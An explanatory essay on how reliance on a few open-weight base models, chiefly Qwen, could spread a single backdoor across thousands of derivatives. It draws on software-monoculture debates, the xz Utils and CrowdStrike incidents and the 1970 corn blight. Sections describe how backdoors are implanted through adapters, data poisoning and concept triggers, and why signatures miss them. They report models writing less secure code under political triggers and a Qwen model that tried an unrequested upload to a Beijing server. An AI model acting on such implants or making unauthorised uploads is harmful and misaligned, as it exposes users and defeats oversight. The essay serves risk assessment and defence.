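# Base-Model Monoculture and Common-Mode Failure in Open-Weight AI Models

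## What does it mean for many AI models to share one base?

Base-model monoculture means that most AI models in use descend from a few starting models, so a fault in one of them can turn up in thousands of products. The worry mainly concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data is public. Developers adapt these models freely, and they currently adapt Alibaba's Qwen models the most. Publishers cannot reliably withdraw a model after releasing it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered its users to excess, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

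A language model is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights, or parameters, are the constants in that calculation. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The result is a file of numbers in which no single line is the rule for writing safe code or refusing a request.

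That general round of training, called pretraining, is the expensive part. It takes an enormous body of text and large clusters of specialized chips, and few organizations have both. The resulting model is useful for almost any language task, so other developers have good reason to start from its weights. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, observed that almost all the best language systems already came from a handful of such models, and they called the trend homogenization. Improvements and defects in a shared model both reach everyone who builds on it. The practice has since spread to commercial products. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, lists a coding model from Cursor and a legal model from Harvey that both start from Moonshot's Kimi, and an in-house Thomson Reuters model that descends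 from Qwen.

A base model, in the sense that matters for monoculture, is any released model that other developers adapt. The term also has a narrower sense, a model fresh from pretraining, but many developers start from a version that the publisher has already trained to follow instructions. A base family is the set of models that one publisher releases under one name, such as Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

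### What adaptation changes and what it leaves alone

A derivative is a model that a developer makes by altering a base model. Its lineage is the chain of models it came from. The common methods of altering a base differ considerably in how much of it they change.

Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as court opinions or customer-service chats. It can change every weight, though usually only slightly. These changes are based only on the examples, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct a behavior that the examples never elicit.

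An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small set of trainable ones. In the usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer takes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the model computes with W + BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Developers often add BA into W before release, and the file then looks like any other full model. Chaos Labs did this with the small Qwen model in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*.

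Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and in general requires that they have the same architecture. When the models all come from the same base, the average includes no weights from an unrelated model that could dilute any flaws in the base. Quantization involves no further training. It stores each weight in fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and the only change to the weights is rounding error.

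Models can also be related more loosely through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Behavior can then pass between models whose weights have no common ancestor, and a family tree that records only weights won't show this link.

### An implant and its reach

Suppose a popular coding model usually writes good code but leaves out the check that stops one user from reading another user's files when the prompt mentions a certain company. This is an implanted behavior if someone deliberately put it into the weights without disclosing it. The company's name is the trigger, the input pattern that sets the behavior off, and an implanted behavior with a trigger is a backdoor. If the model omits the check for 80 of every 100 prompts that contain the name, the attack success rate is 80 percent.

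Suppose three hundred firms adapt this model. Each tests its own derivative on its own tasks, has no reason to type the company's name, and finds nothing wrong. When an attacker exploits the missing check, the products of unrelated firms break in the same way. Engineers call this common-mode failure, meaning that many systems fail from one shared cause. Using a second model as a backup to review code written by the first also gives a firm little protection against this flaw if both models descend from the same base.

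The blast radius is the share of models or deployments that one compromised base would affect. It can be smaller than the base's share of derivatives, because adaptation may destroy the implant in some of them. If s is the share of derivatives that descend from the base, and q is the survival rate, the fraction of those in which the implant still works, then the blast radius is s × q. For example, a base with 30 percent of derivatives and a q of 0.5 has a blast radius of 15 percent. The value of q in practice has to be measured by experiment.

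Building a backdoored model takes little effort. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a demonstration model that one developer trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models of different architectures, using a separate LoRA adapter for each. This work, done for the security company AISLE, used a concept as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, so defenders have no string to search for. Researchers built all of these models themselves, so the examples show only that such backdoors are feasible.

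### Why a valid signature is not enough

Careful organizations check a download in two ways. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole file, and changing even one bit changes it. A digital signature ties that checksum to a key that only the publisher should hold. Both methods work as well on weights as on any other file, and they stop a real attack in which a stranger uploads a doctored copy of a well-known model under a plausible name.

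A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the publisher signed them, the signature is still valid, and every customer who verifies it receives the backdoor.

A buyer who is suspicious of conventional software can take the program apart. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an analyst can work out a full description of a program's behavior from its binary file, but nobody can do anything close to that with a model's weights. Semgrep also cites Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code revealed nothing. Testing a model is of limited help because tests only sample its behavior, and a million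 prompts without the backdoor's trigger give almost no information about what the model does with it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes groundwork for a scanner that would look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself.

### How an implant could enter a base

The publisher could put it there, on its own initiative or under pressure from a government. The publisher would not need to break in, and it controls both the training and how the training is described.

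An intruder or a disloyal employee could insert a backdoor without the publisher's knowledge, by altering the finished weights before anyone signs them or by tampering with the training code. Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains, with many stages of modification and redistribution, make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. Their point applies mostly to what happens after a base is released, but a base also has its own supply chain of data vendors, contractors and borrowed tools.

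An attacker can poison training data without any access to the publisher, by writing text that pairs a trigger with the unwanted behavior and leaving it where the publisher is likely to collect it. Semgrep cites research by Anthropic that found a small number of poisoned samples was enough, even in a huge training set, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the model. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) records the exposure of a covert trade in injecting false data and backdoors into large models, although the entry is a machine-written summary and does not identify any affected base.

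A signature check passes in all of these cases. The cases differ in who is at fault and in how far the damage is likely to spread. A publisher can choose to alter one of its models or all of them, an intruder may reach only one training run, and a poisoned web page can end up in the training data of several competing publishers.

### Four levels at which models can share a cause

"Built on Qwen" is too coarse a description for estimating how far the damage from a compromised model would spread. Alibaba Cloud says it has more than 325 open models, and publishers often train the different sizes and generations in a family separately. An implant in one model's weights is therefore not necessarily present in another's.

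The narrowest level is the checkpoint, one saved set of weights. Above it is the model generation, whose members usually share much of their data and training method. Next is the publisher, whose generations share staff, computer systems and stores of data. The widest level is the legal jurisdiction, where several publishers answer to the same laws and regulators. The table shows how the blast radius changes with the level for a hypothetical population of 1,000 derivatives, assuming half of the affected ones keep the implant.

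| Level of the shared cause | Example of a cause | Derivatives exposed | Blast radius at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One checkpoint | An intruder alters one file before release | 60 | 3% |
| One generation | Poisoned data enters a common training set | 200 | 10% |
| One publisher | An insider controls the training code for years | 450 | 22.5% |
| One jurisdiction | A law obliges all publishers to train in a behavior | 650 | 32.5% |

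Attacks at the wide levels are harder because the attacker has to get the implant into many separate training runs without anyone noticing. So the attack that would affect the most models is probably not the most likely one, at least when the implant has to stay secret.

Models from the same jurisdiction already share behavior that the state openly requires. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a researcher at Origin describes a filing system in which developers submit keyword blocklists and test questions, and regulators try out the model before deployment. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text, and found that the Chinese models framed answers in line with the state's position 12.89 percent of the time, against 3.98 percent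 for the others. On Chinese-language prompts, all seven Chinese models scored above both non-Chinese models, though two models are a small comparison group.

Research on the models' internals offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a feature, meaning a recognizable pattern of internal activity, for alignment with the Chinese government in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3. However, DeepSeek has distilled some versions of R1 into Qwen models, so part of such an overlap could come from shared lineage rather than from law.

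### Whether anyone has found a deliberate implant

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a deliberate implant in any widely used open-weight base. Semgrep said in July that there was no public evidence of one. The researcher at Origin looked for a state that supplies its laboratories with ready-made backdoors and found none on record. This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software, because the tools for detecting implants are poor. Several findings do resemble the coding example above, and some people call them backdoors.

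The most careful of these is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty coding tasks and varied only an irrelevant remark about the customer, using 30,250 prompts in all. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19 percent of the code when there was no remark, and in 27.2 percent when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have had the side effect of attaching negative associations to words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. The bias also appeared, often in a more extreme form, in a version of R1 that DeepSeek had distilled into a Llama model, so it had passed from one base family to another.

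Booz Allen (2026) compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote code with more vulnerabilities when the user seemed to work for the US government, 130 percent more in one case, while the American model did not. Because the comparison included only one American model, it cannot establish that country of origin caused the difference.

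Luria, whose company Hirundo sells a remedy, reports a stricter test that counted only apps that a working attack could break into. Qwen3-Coder built the same web service for different customers, 190 times for each defense contractor. 三村 (2026) reports in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* that attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for an American contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. A simple comparison of proportions with samples of that size puts the gap at a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation but remains a real possibility.

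Luria presents the result as proof that the weakness lies in the weights. That is hardly in doubt for a model that testers run themselves, and it doesn't show how the weakness got there. Hirundo's other result may be more informative, because removing the model's political alignment also closed the gap in code security. This is roughly what we would expect if CrowdStrike's side-effect explanation is right.

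Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (October 26, 2026) reported the case that drew the most attention. Cohere, a Canadian company whose own models compete with Qwen, had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model ruled out using tools in its written reasoning, but then issued a command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the connection. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, though a service that handles 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts.

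The behavior could have an innocent explanation. Companies train such models in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for finishing tasks. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same.

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) lends this some support. The security company replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times and let the model fill in the destination. The model produced 52 different host names, some invalid, whereas an implant for stealing data would presumably need an address that its owner controls. But Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that the replays begin after the model has started a tool call, so they cannot show how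 often it decides to upload something unasked. One early skeptic went through the raw records Cohere released and found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere takes no position on intent and holds that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can settle it.

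## What was the argument against software monoculture, and did it hold up?

The argument that shared software is dangerous in itself goes back at least to the 1990s, and by the early 2000s the main worry was Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case for it. The seven contributors included Dan Geer, a security engineer trained in biostatistics, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The report was published by a trade body that had warned about software monopolies during Microsoft's antitrust trial, and critics saw the report partly as a move in that fight.

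### The case made in 2003

An attack on a computer exploits a flaw in its software. Computers with the same software have the same flaws, so someone who has worked out how to break into one can break into the others with almost no extra work. In 2003 nearly every desktop computer ran Windows, which had made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States the year before.

Connecting the computers makes this worse. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine on its own. On a mixed network it has to work on many kinds of software to keep spreading, but on a network of near-identical machines the same attack can work on nearly every machine. Geer and colleagues called the result cascade failure. Their examples were Nimda, which could get in through any of five vulnerabilities, and Slammer, which spread through a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched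 six months earlier, though many owners had never installed the patch.

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, meaning spare copies, which works well against random faults. Suppose a server and its identical backup each have a 1 percent chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of each other. The chance that both break down that day is one in 10,000. If the breakdowns instead come from an attack that reaches both servers and exploits a flaw they share, both fail together, and the chance is one in 100. Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket to a shared software flaw in 1996. The backup processor crashed on an unhandled error, and the primary processor crashed on the same error immediately afterward.

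The only protection against a shared flaw is to use more than one kind of system. The report therefore proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. It also recommended that Microsoft publish its interfaces so that customers could switch to other systems.

The report also contains a separate argument that is easy to confuse with this one. Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, so the report estimated that it should have had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate assumed that flaws were unintentional and multiplied with complexity, and that complexity grew as the square of the amount of code. If the estimate is right, it is a reason to avoid Windows even if everyone then moves to the same replacement, so it is not an argument against monoculture as such. The assumption that flaws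 are unintentional matters more for AI models, and it does not hold in one of the cases below.

### What the critics answered

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer and a friend of most of the contributors, had turned down an invitation to join them. In *Re: Personal Firewall Day?* (2003), he objected to the comparison with biology. He argued that a crop cannot acquire resistance to a new disease from a neighboring field, whereas defenses spread between computers all the time through firewall rules, antivirus signatures and mailing lists on which administrators warn one another. He also thought the report was really a complaint about what customers chose to buy. In *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS* (2005), he added that the cost of running systems rises steeply as they become more varied.

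Mike Gunderloy, a software developer, pointed out in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* that popularity alone could not explain the worms. The Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's equivalent and had not suffered comparable outbreaks. He attributed the difference to shoddy code and attackers' dislike of Microsoft. The correction is fair, because the expected damage from a shared component depends on both how likely it is to be flawed and how many people use it, and the monoculture argument is only about the number of users.

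Geer defended his position in 2004 against Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. In his speech, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he conceded that getting out of a monoculture is neither cheap nor easy. Charney mostly attacked the remedy. He said that if two operating systems split the market evenly, attackers would learn to write for both, and they might not even need to, since Slammer had caused havoc by infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on the internet. He also cited Southwest Airlines, which flies only Boeing 737s. One grounding order would stop the whole fleet, but the airline accepts that risk because any pilot or mechanic can work on any plane. In his account of the debate, *Monoculture Debate* (Princeton CITP), Ed Felten agreed with Geer that monoculture is a danger and with Charney that its critics had no compelling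 cure.

Schneier himself came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he restated the argument he had signed in 2003 and then listed three flaws in it.

Computers with the same software are still not as alike as potatoes of one variety. They sit behind different firewalls, run different antivirus programs and have different patches installed. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, which is at most about 1 percent.

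Diversity also costs more than the argument implies. A company that ran half its machines on Windows and half on Linux would pay more than one that ran a single system, though not twice as much, because some of the expertise overlaps. It might also be less safe, since experts in one system can secure it better than generalists can secure two.

The remaining flaw is that people can't afford enough diversity for it to help. Traditional potato farmers in South America rely on hundreds of varieties, but Schneier considers two operating systems little better than one. Worse, an intruder needs to breach only the weakest component of a network, so each additional system is another possible way in. He concluded that monoculture is dangerous but that protecting the infrastructure people already have matters more.

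Whether a second system adds a weak point depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get into one particular company benefits if that company runs several systems, but one trying to wipe as many hard disks as possible does not, because each flaw reaches fewer of them. A commenter on Felten's post described a case in between, in which three operating systems each have a third of the market. If an attacker needs only a few percent of all machines to flood the internet with traffic, a flaw in any of the three is enough, and the world is about three times more exposed than with a single system. Felten accepted this for flooding attacks but not for disk-wiping.

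Gunderloy's essay points toward a way around part of Schneier's objection. He advised each IT department to standardize on one product, from whatever source. If different departments choose different products, each organization keeps its expertise and its single point to guard, while the population as a whole is diverse. The same would be true of firms that each build on one AI model, provided they do not all choose the same one.

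Shortly before Microsoft released Windows Vista, eWeek's *Beware the Windows Monoculture* noted that the massive cascading failures feared in the 2003 report had not happened. The NotPetya worm of 2017 came closer. It spread among Windows machines and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. By then, though, Microsoft had found an easier substitute for diversity, which let everyone keep the same operating system but present attackers with somewhat different targets. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Vista was to scramble code so that copies of Windows would differ from one another. This technique, called memory randomization, places parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so an attack that relies on finding something at a fixed address tends to crash the program instead of taking it over.

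### When diversification pays

Much of this dispute was about effects whose size nobody had calculated. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) models how a single firm weighs the benefits of uniformity, such as compatibility and cheaper administration, against the downtime that follows when many machines fail together.

The firm runs software 1 on a fraction x of its N machines and software 2 on the rest. Attacks that work on software 1 arrive at rate a, and attacks that work on software 2 arrive at rate m × a, where m reflects relative market share. Attacks that exploit a vulnerability common to both arrive at rate c × a. A machine that an attack can reach fails with probability π.

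The expected number of failures in a given period comes from multiplying each kind of attack by the machines it can reach:

a(1 − c) × Nxπ + a(m − c) × N(1 − x)π + ac × Nπ = aNπ[x + m(1 − x)]

If the two products attract attacks equally often, m is 1 and the expression becomes aNπ, which does not depend on the mix x or the overlap c. Splitting the machines between two products therefore does not reduce the average number of failures. It makes attacks more frequent and each one smaller.

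The gain comes from shorter repair queues. Suppose 100 machines fail at once and one technician needs an hour for each. The first is down for one hour and the last for 100, and the total across all 100 is 5,050 machine-hours. If the same machines fail in two separate batches of 50, the total is 2,550. The table extends this example to an average year. It assumes that software 1 is attacked once a year, that each attack knocks out every machine it can reach, and that repairs are finished before the next attack.

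| How the firm deploys 100 machines | Overlap c | Relative attack rate m | Machine-hours lost per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All on software 1 | – | – | 5,050 |
| Half on each | 0 | 1 | 2,550 |
| Half on each | 0.2 | 1 | 3,050 |
| Half on each | 0.5 | 1 | 3,800 |
| Half on each | 0.2 | 3 | 5,600 |

Overlap reduces the benefit of diversity, and at c = 1 it would eliminate it. In the last row, the firm has moved half its machines to a product that attracts three times as many attacks, and it would have done better not to move them. This fits the paper's formal result that diversity gives the better distribution of losses when the two products have comparable attack rates. "Better" here means second-order stochastic dominance, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer that distribution, however strong or weak their dislike.

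The working paper *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* explains how diversifying software differs from diversifying a share portfolio. Diversifying a portfolio reduces variation but leaves the expected return the same, so it appeals only to risk-averse investors. In the paper's software model, homogeneity raises the expected loss itself because repairs take longer. Even a firm that is indifferent to risk should therefore want some diversity, though it still has to weigh this against the extra cost of running two systems.

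A similar queue could form for AI models. If a popular base were found to be compromised, everyone who had built on it would need a new base at the same time, along with the specialists and computing time to redo the adaptation. The quantity to watch would be c. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* extended this line of research because different products can share vulnerabilities. Different base families may share them too.

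All of this is still theory. Eighteen years after the report on Windows, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) still described the benefit of software diversity as intuitive but not yet quantified. For now, the best evidence is what happened when a widely shared component failed.

### A bad update: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. It runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack, and one sent on July 19, 2024 contained a mistake. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes a mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed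 Windows.

The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, it crashed more than eight million devices in those 78 minutes. Tufin, a network-security vendor, gives the early estimate as 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, and adds that Microsoft later said this counted only the devices that had sent in crash reports. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

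Geer and colleagues were right on the central point. Airports had redundant check-in kiosks, but the kiosks went down together because they all ran the same program. CrowdStrike's own update system, not a worm, delivered the fault, and it reached every connected machine faster than most worms could have. The system exists to spread immunity quickly, which Ranum had praised, but the same speed lets a faulty update disable every connected machine within an hour.

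The outage is weaker evidence that diversity is the remedy. Jason Arbon, who runs a software-testing company, told the Foundation for American Innovation that a staged rollout, which means updating a few kiosks and checking that they still work before continuing, would have limited the damage. This costs far less than buying a second security product. But it helps only when the fault appears on the first few machines. A backdoor that stays inactive until triggered would pass through every stage without causing trouble.

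### A planted flaw: xz Utils, 2024

In the spring of 2024, somebody came close to putting a backdoor into a large part of the world's Linux servers. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes, and a volunteer had maintained it largely alone for years. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful patches, gained the maintainer's trust and eventually got the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released on February 24 and March 9, contained a backdoor. On affected machines, it attached itself to the program that handles remote logins and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands.

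The attacker had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it was in the release archive but missing from the public source repository, where reviewers would normally look. Jia Tan signed the releases with a genuine key, so checking the signature would not have revealed the harmful code.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. Logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should have, and he traced the delay to the compression library. He published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the code had reached testing and fast-moving editions of Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and others, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

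The number of Linux distributions would have been a poor guide to the risk, because Debian and Fedora have separate teams and release processes, yet both adopted the same compression library. Smaller differences did help. The backdoor worked only on one family of processors, and only where the login program loaded the library, as it did on some distributions but not others. The slow release schedule of the stable editions helped most, because it kept systems from all adopting the new version at once.

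The attack also departs from the 2003 assumption that flaws are accidental. Widespread reliance on one component increases the damage from any flaw in it, whether accidental or planted. It also gives attackers more reason to plant flaws there, since they gain the most from two years of patient work when they target a component that everyone uses.

Freund's discovery would be hard to repeat with a language model. The xz backdoor was extra code, which took time to run. Implanting a behavior in a model changes the values of its weights but not how many there are, so the model does the same amount of arithmetic for each word and runs no slower. Once Freund was suspicious, he could also examine the library's code to see what it did, which nobody can yet do reliably with weights.

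### A shared parent: southern corn leaf blight, 1970

The closest parallel to models derived from one base is the American corn crop of 1970. Farmers were growing many different hybrids from competing seed companies, but still lost a large part of the crop to a single weakness the hybrids shared. The Irish potato famine, which Schneier used, is a less fitting parallel because Irish farmers were growing genetically identical plants.

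Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines. They have to keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, and for decades crews did this by walking the fields and pulling off the tassels by hand. In the 1950s breeders found they could avoid this work by using plants that produce no usable pollen because of their cytoplasm, a type known as Texas, or T. A corn plant inherits its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, only from its mother. The cytoplasm contains the mitochondria, which have a little DNA of their own.

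Breeders could therefore combine T cytoplasm with almost any set of nuclear genes. The hybrids they bred differed in yield, height, the soil they suited and length of season, but all had the same mitochondria. By 1970 about 85 percent of the corn planted in the United States carried T cytoplasm.

Then a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from the Gulf states. The strain made a toxin that attacked T mitochondria but had little effect on normal ones. The country lost about 15 percent of its corn, worth roughly $1 billion at the time. Average yields fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to about 72 in 1970.

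AI models closely resemble this case. Developers who fine-tune the same base, one for legal work and another for medicine, are doing something like a breeder selecting nuclear genes. Their products differ in every way they care about but can share a weakness in a part neither developer examined. Counting hybrids would have made the crop look diverse, just as counting model names on a download site can make the market look diverse. Developers use a ready-made base to save the cost of pretraining, much as breeders used T cytoplasm to save labor.

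Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that corn with T cytoplasm was unusually prone to the disease, but American trials did not confirm it because the new strain of the fungus was not yet common in American fields. AI developers can miss a backdoor for the same reason, when their benchmark doesn't include the trigger.

Corn differs from AI models in that breeding passed the cytoplasm on unchanged, so every hybrid with a T mother had the full weakness, whereas fine-tuning may destroy an implant. Even in corn, 85 percent of the crop was exposed but only 15 percent was lost, largely because the weather in much of the Corn Belt did not suit the fungus.

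The other difference is in recovery, which was quick for corn because seed companies still had lines with normal cytoplasm and still knew how to pull tassels. They multiplied the old seed over the winter, some of it in warmer climates, and average yields were back to about 88 bushels in 1971, with help from better weather. For AI models, the equivalent would be at least one other capable base family that somebody continues to maintain, even if few developers use it.

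### Which premises carry over to model weights

The original argument was about programs that spread by themselves, contain accidental flaws and receive regular updates. Model weights differ on all three points, and some of these differences lower the risk while others raise it.

| Premise | In ordinary software | In model weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading | A worm copies itself between machines in minutes | An implant spreads only when developers download and adapt a model, over months | Mostly not, which gives defenders more time if anyone notices |
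| Patching | The vendor fixes one program and sends the fix to everyone | Derivatives have no update channel from the base, and each developer has to rebuild | No, which removes the critics' best answer |
| Differences in configuration | Firewalls, settings and patch levels stop many attacks | Fine-tuning may weaken an implant, and limits on tools and network access restrict what it can do | In part, to a degree that only experiments can show |
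| Flaws placed deliberately before distribution | The 2003 report assumed there were none; xz Utils was an exception | The central worry, and inspection is much harder than for code | The 2003 argument left it out, and it makes concentration more dangerous |

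## How concentrated are open-weight derivatives on a few bases?

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new derivatives of open-weight language models was 69 percent in February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier. Meta's Llama had 11 percent. Qwen's share is the nearest equivalent to the roughly 85 percent of American corn that had the same cytoplasm in 1970.

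### Counting derivatives

Nearly all counts of derivatives use data from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. Uploaders can add a tag that names a model's parent. Lambert and Brand collected these tags and kept a derivative only if its parent was on their list of about 1,500 prominent language models, which excludes image generators and other specialized tools. They also required more than five lifetime downloads, which removes many abandoned tests. Finally, they dropped files that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer, in formats such as GGUF and MLX, because small popular models have a great many of these copies.

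If a developer fine-tunes somebody else's repackaged copy of Qwen and tags that copy as the parent, the filters exclude the new model unless the copy is on the list. The figures therefore mostly describe first-generation derivatives. The download threshold also lets some spam through, and this caused a false spike in June 2024.

February 2026 may also have been an unusually good month for Qwen, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 to March 2026, with Qwen accounting for at least 40 percent of new derivatives and Llama and Google's Gemma for about 10 percent each.

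Hugging Face publishes its own count of all the derivatives that have accumulated on its site. In the summer 2026 edition, quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which implies roughly 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the fall edition, Qwen's total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which is about where three more months at that pace would have brought it.

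Qwen's lead over Google is less than two to one in this accumulated total, compared with about seven to one over Gemma in the February figures. The ratios differ partly because the total still includes everything developers built before Qwen became popular. Google's number also covers every kind of model it publishes, probably including image classifiers much older than Gemma. Hugging Face may also be counting repackaged copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer edition, mentions 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54. If the total includes these conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it.

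Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice as many as Hugging Face had counted that week. Alibaba may be including other platforms, such as its own ModelScope, or using a looser definition of "derivative". The Hugging Face number is the better one to use because outsiders can at least check it against public tags.

Most of the open-weight models above 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were also derived from Chinese bases. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, citing Hugging Face's summer edition, describes them as fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. The main American originals at that size were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

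Nvidia and AMD, which make chips, each released more than 200 new models in the period, many of them adjusted to run well on their own hardware. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size. A good part of the American total therefore probably consists of Chinese models converted to a different file format, so the total is weak evidence of what American companies sell.

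### What Korean developers build on

Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports that 49.3 percent were built on Chinese base models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023.

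The models came from a larger set of 7,939 that 1,993 Korean accounts had published over the years, according to *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026). The set includes only language models that someone had trained further or adapted for a particular use. Nearly all of the rise in the Chinese share is recent. It was 7.2 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. The American share fell from 79.5 percent in 2023 to less than half of that.

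Qwen accounted for 864 of the 1,845 models, or 46.8 percent, followed by Gemma with 14.7 percent and Llama with 13.8 percent. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports 171 derivatives of LG's EXAONE, the leading Korean family, and 49 of Kakao's Kanana. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese model best known to the Korean public, had 19. The study attributes Qwen's popularity to its many sizes, its support for 119 languages and its supply of development tools.

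The other Chinese laboratories together supplied the bases for only 2.5 percent of the Korean derivatives. The worldwide split was even more lopsided in February 2026, when 70 percent of new derivatives descended from Chinese models and 69 percent from Qwen alone. Compromising every Qwen model would therefore affect almost as many derivatives as a law that bound every Chinese publisher.

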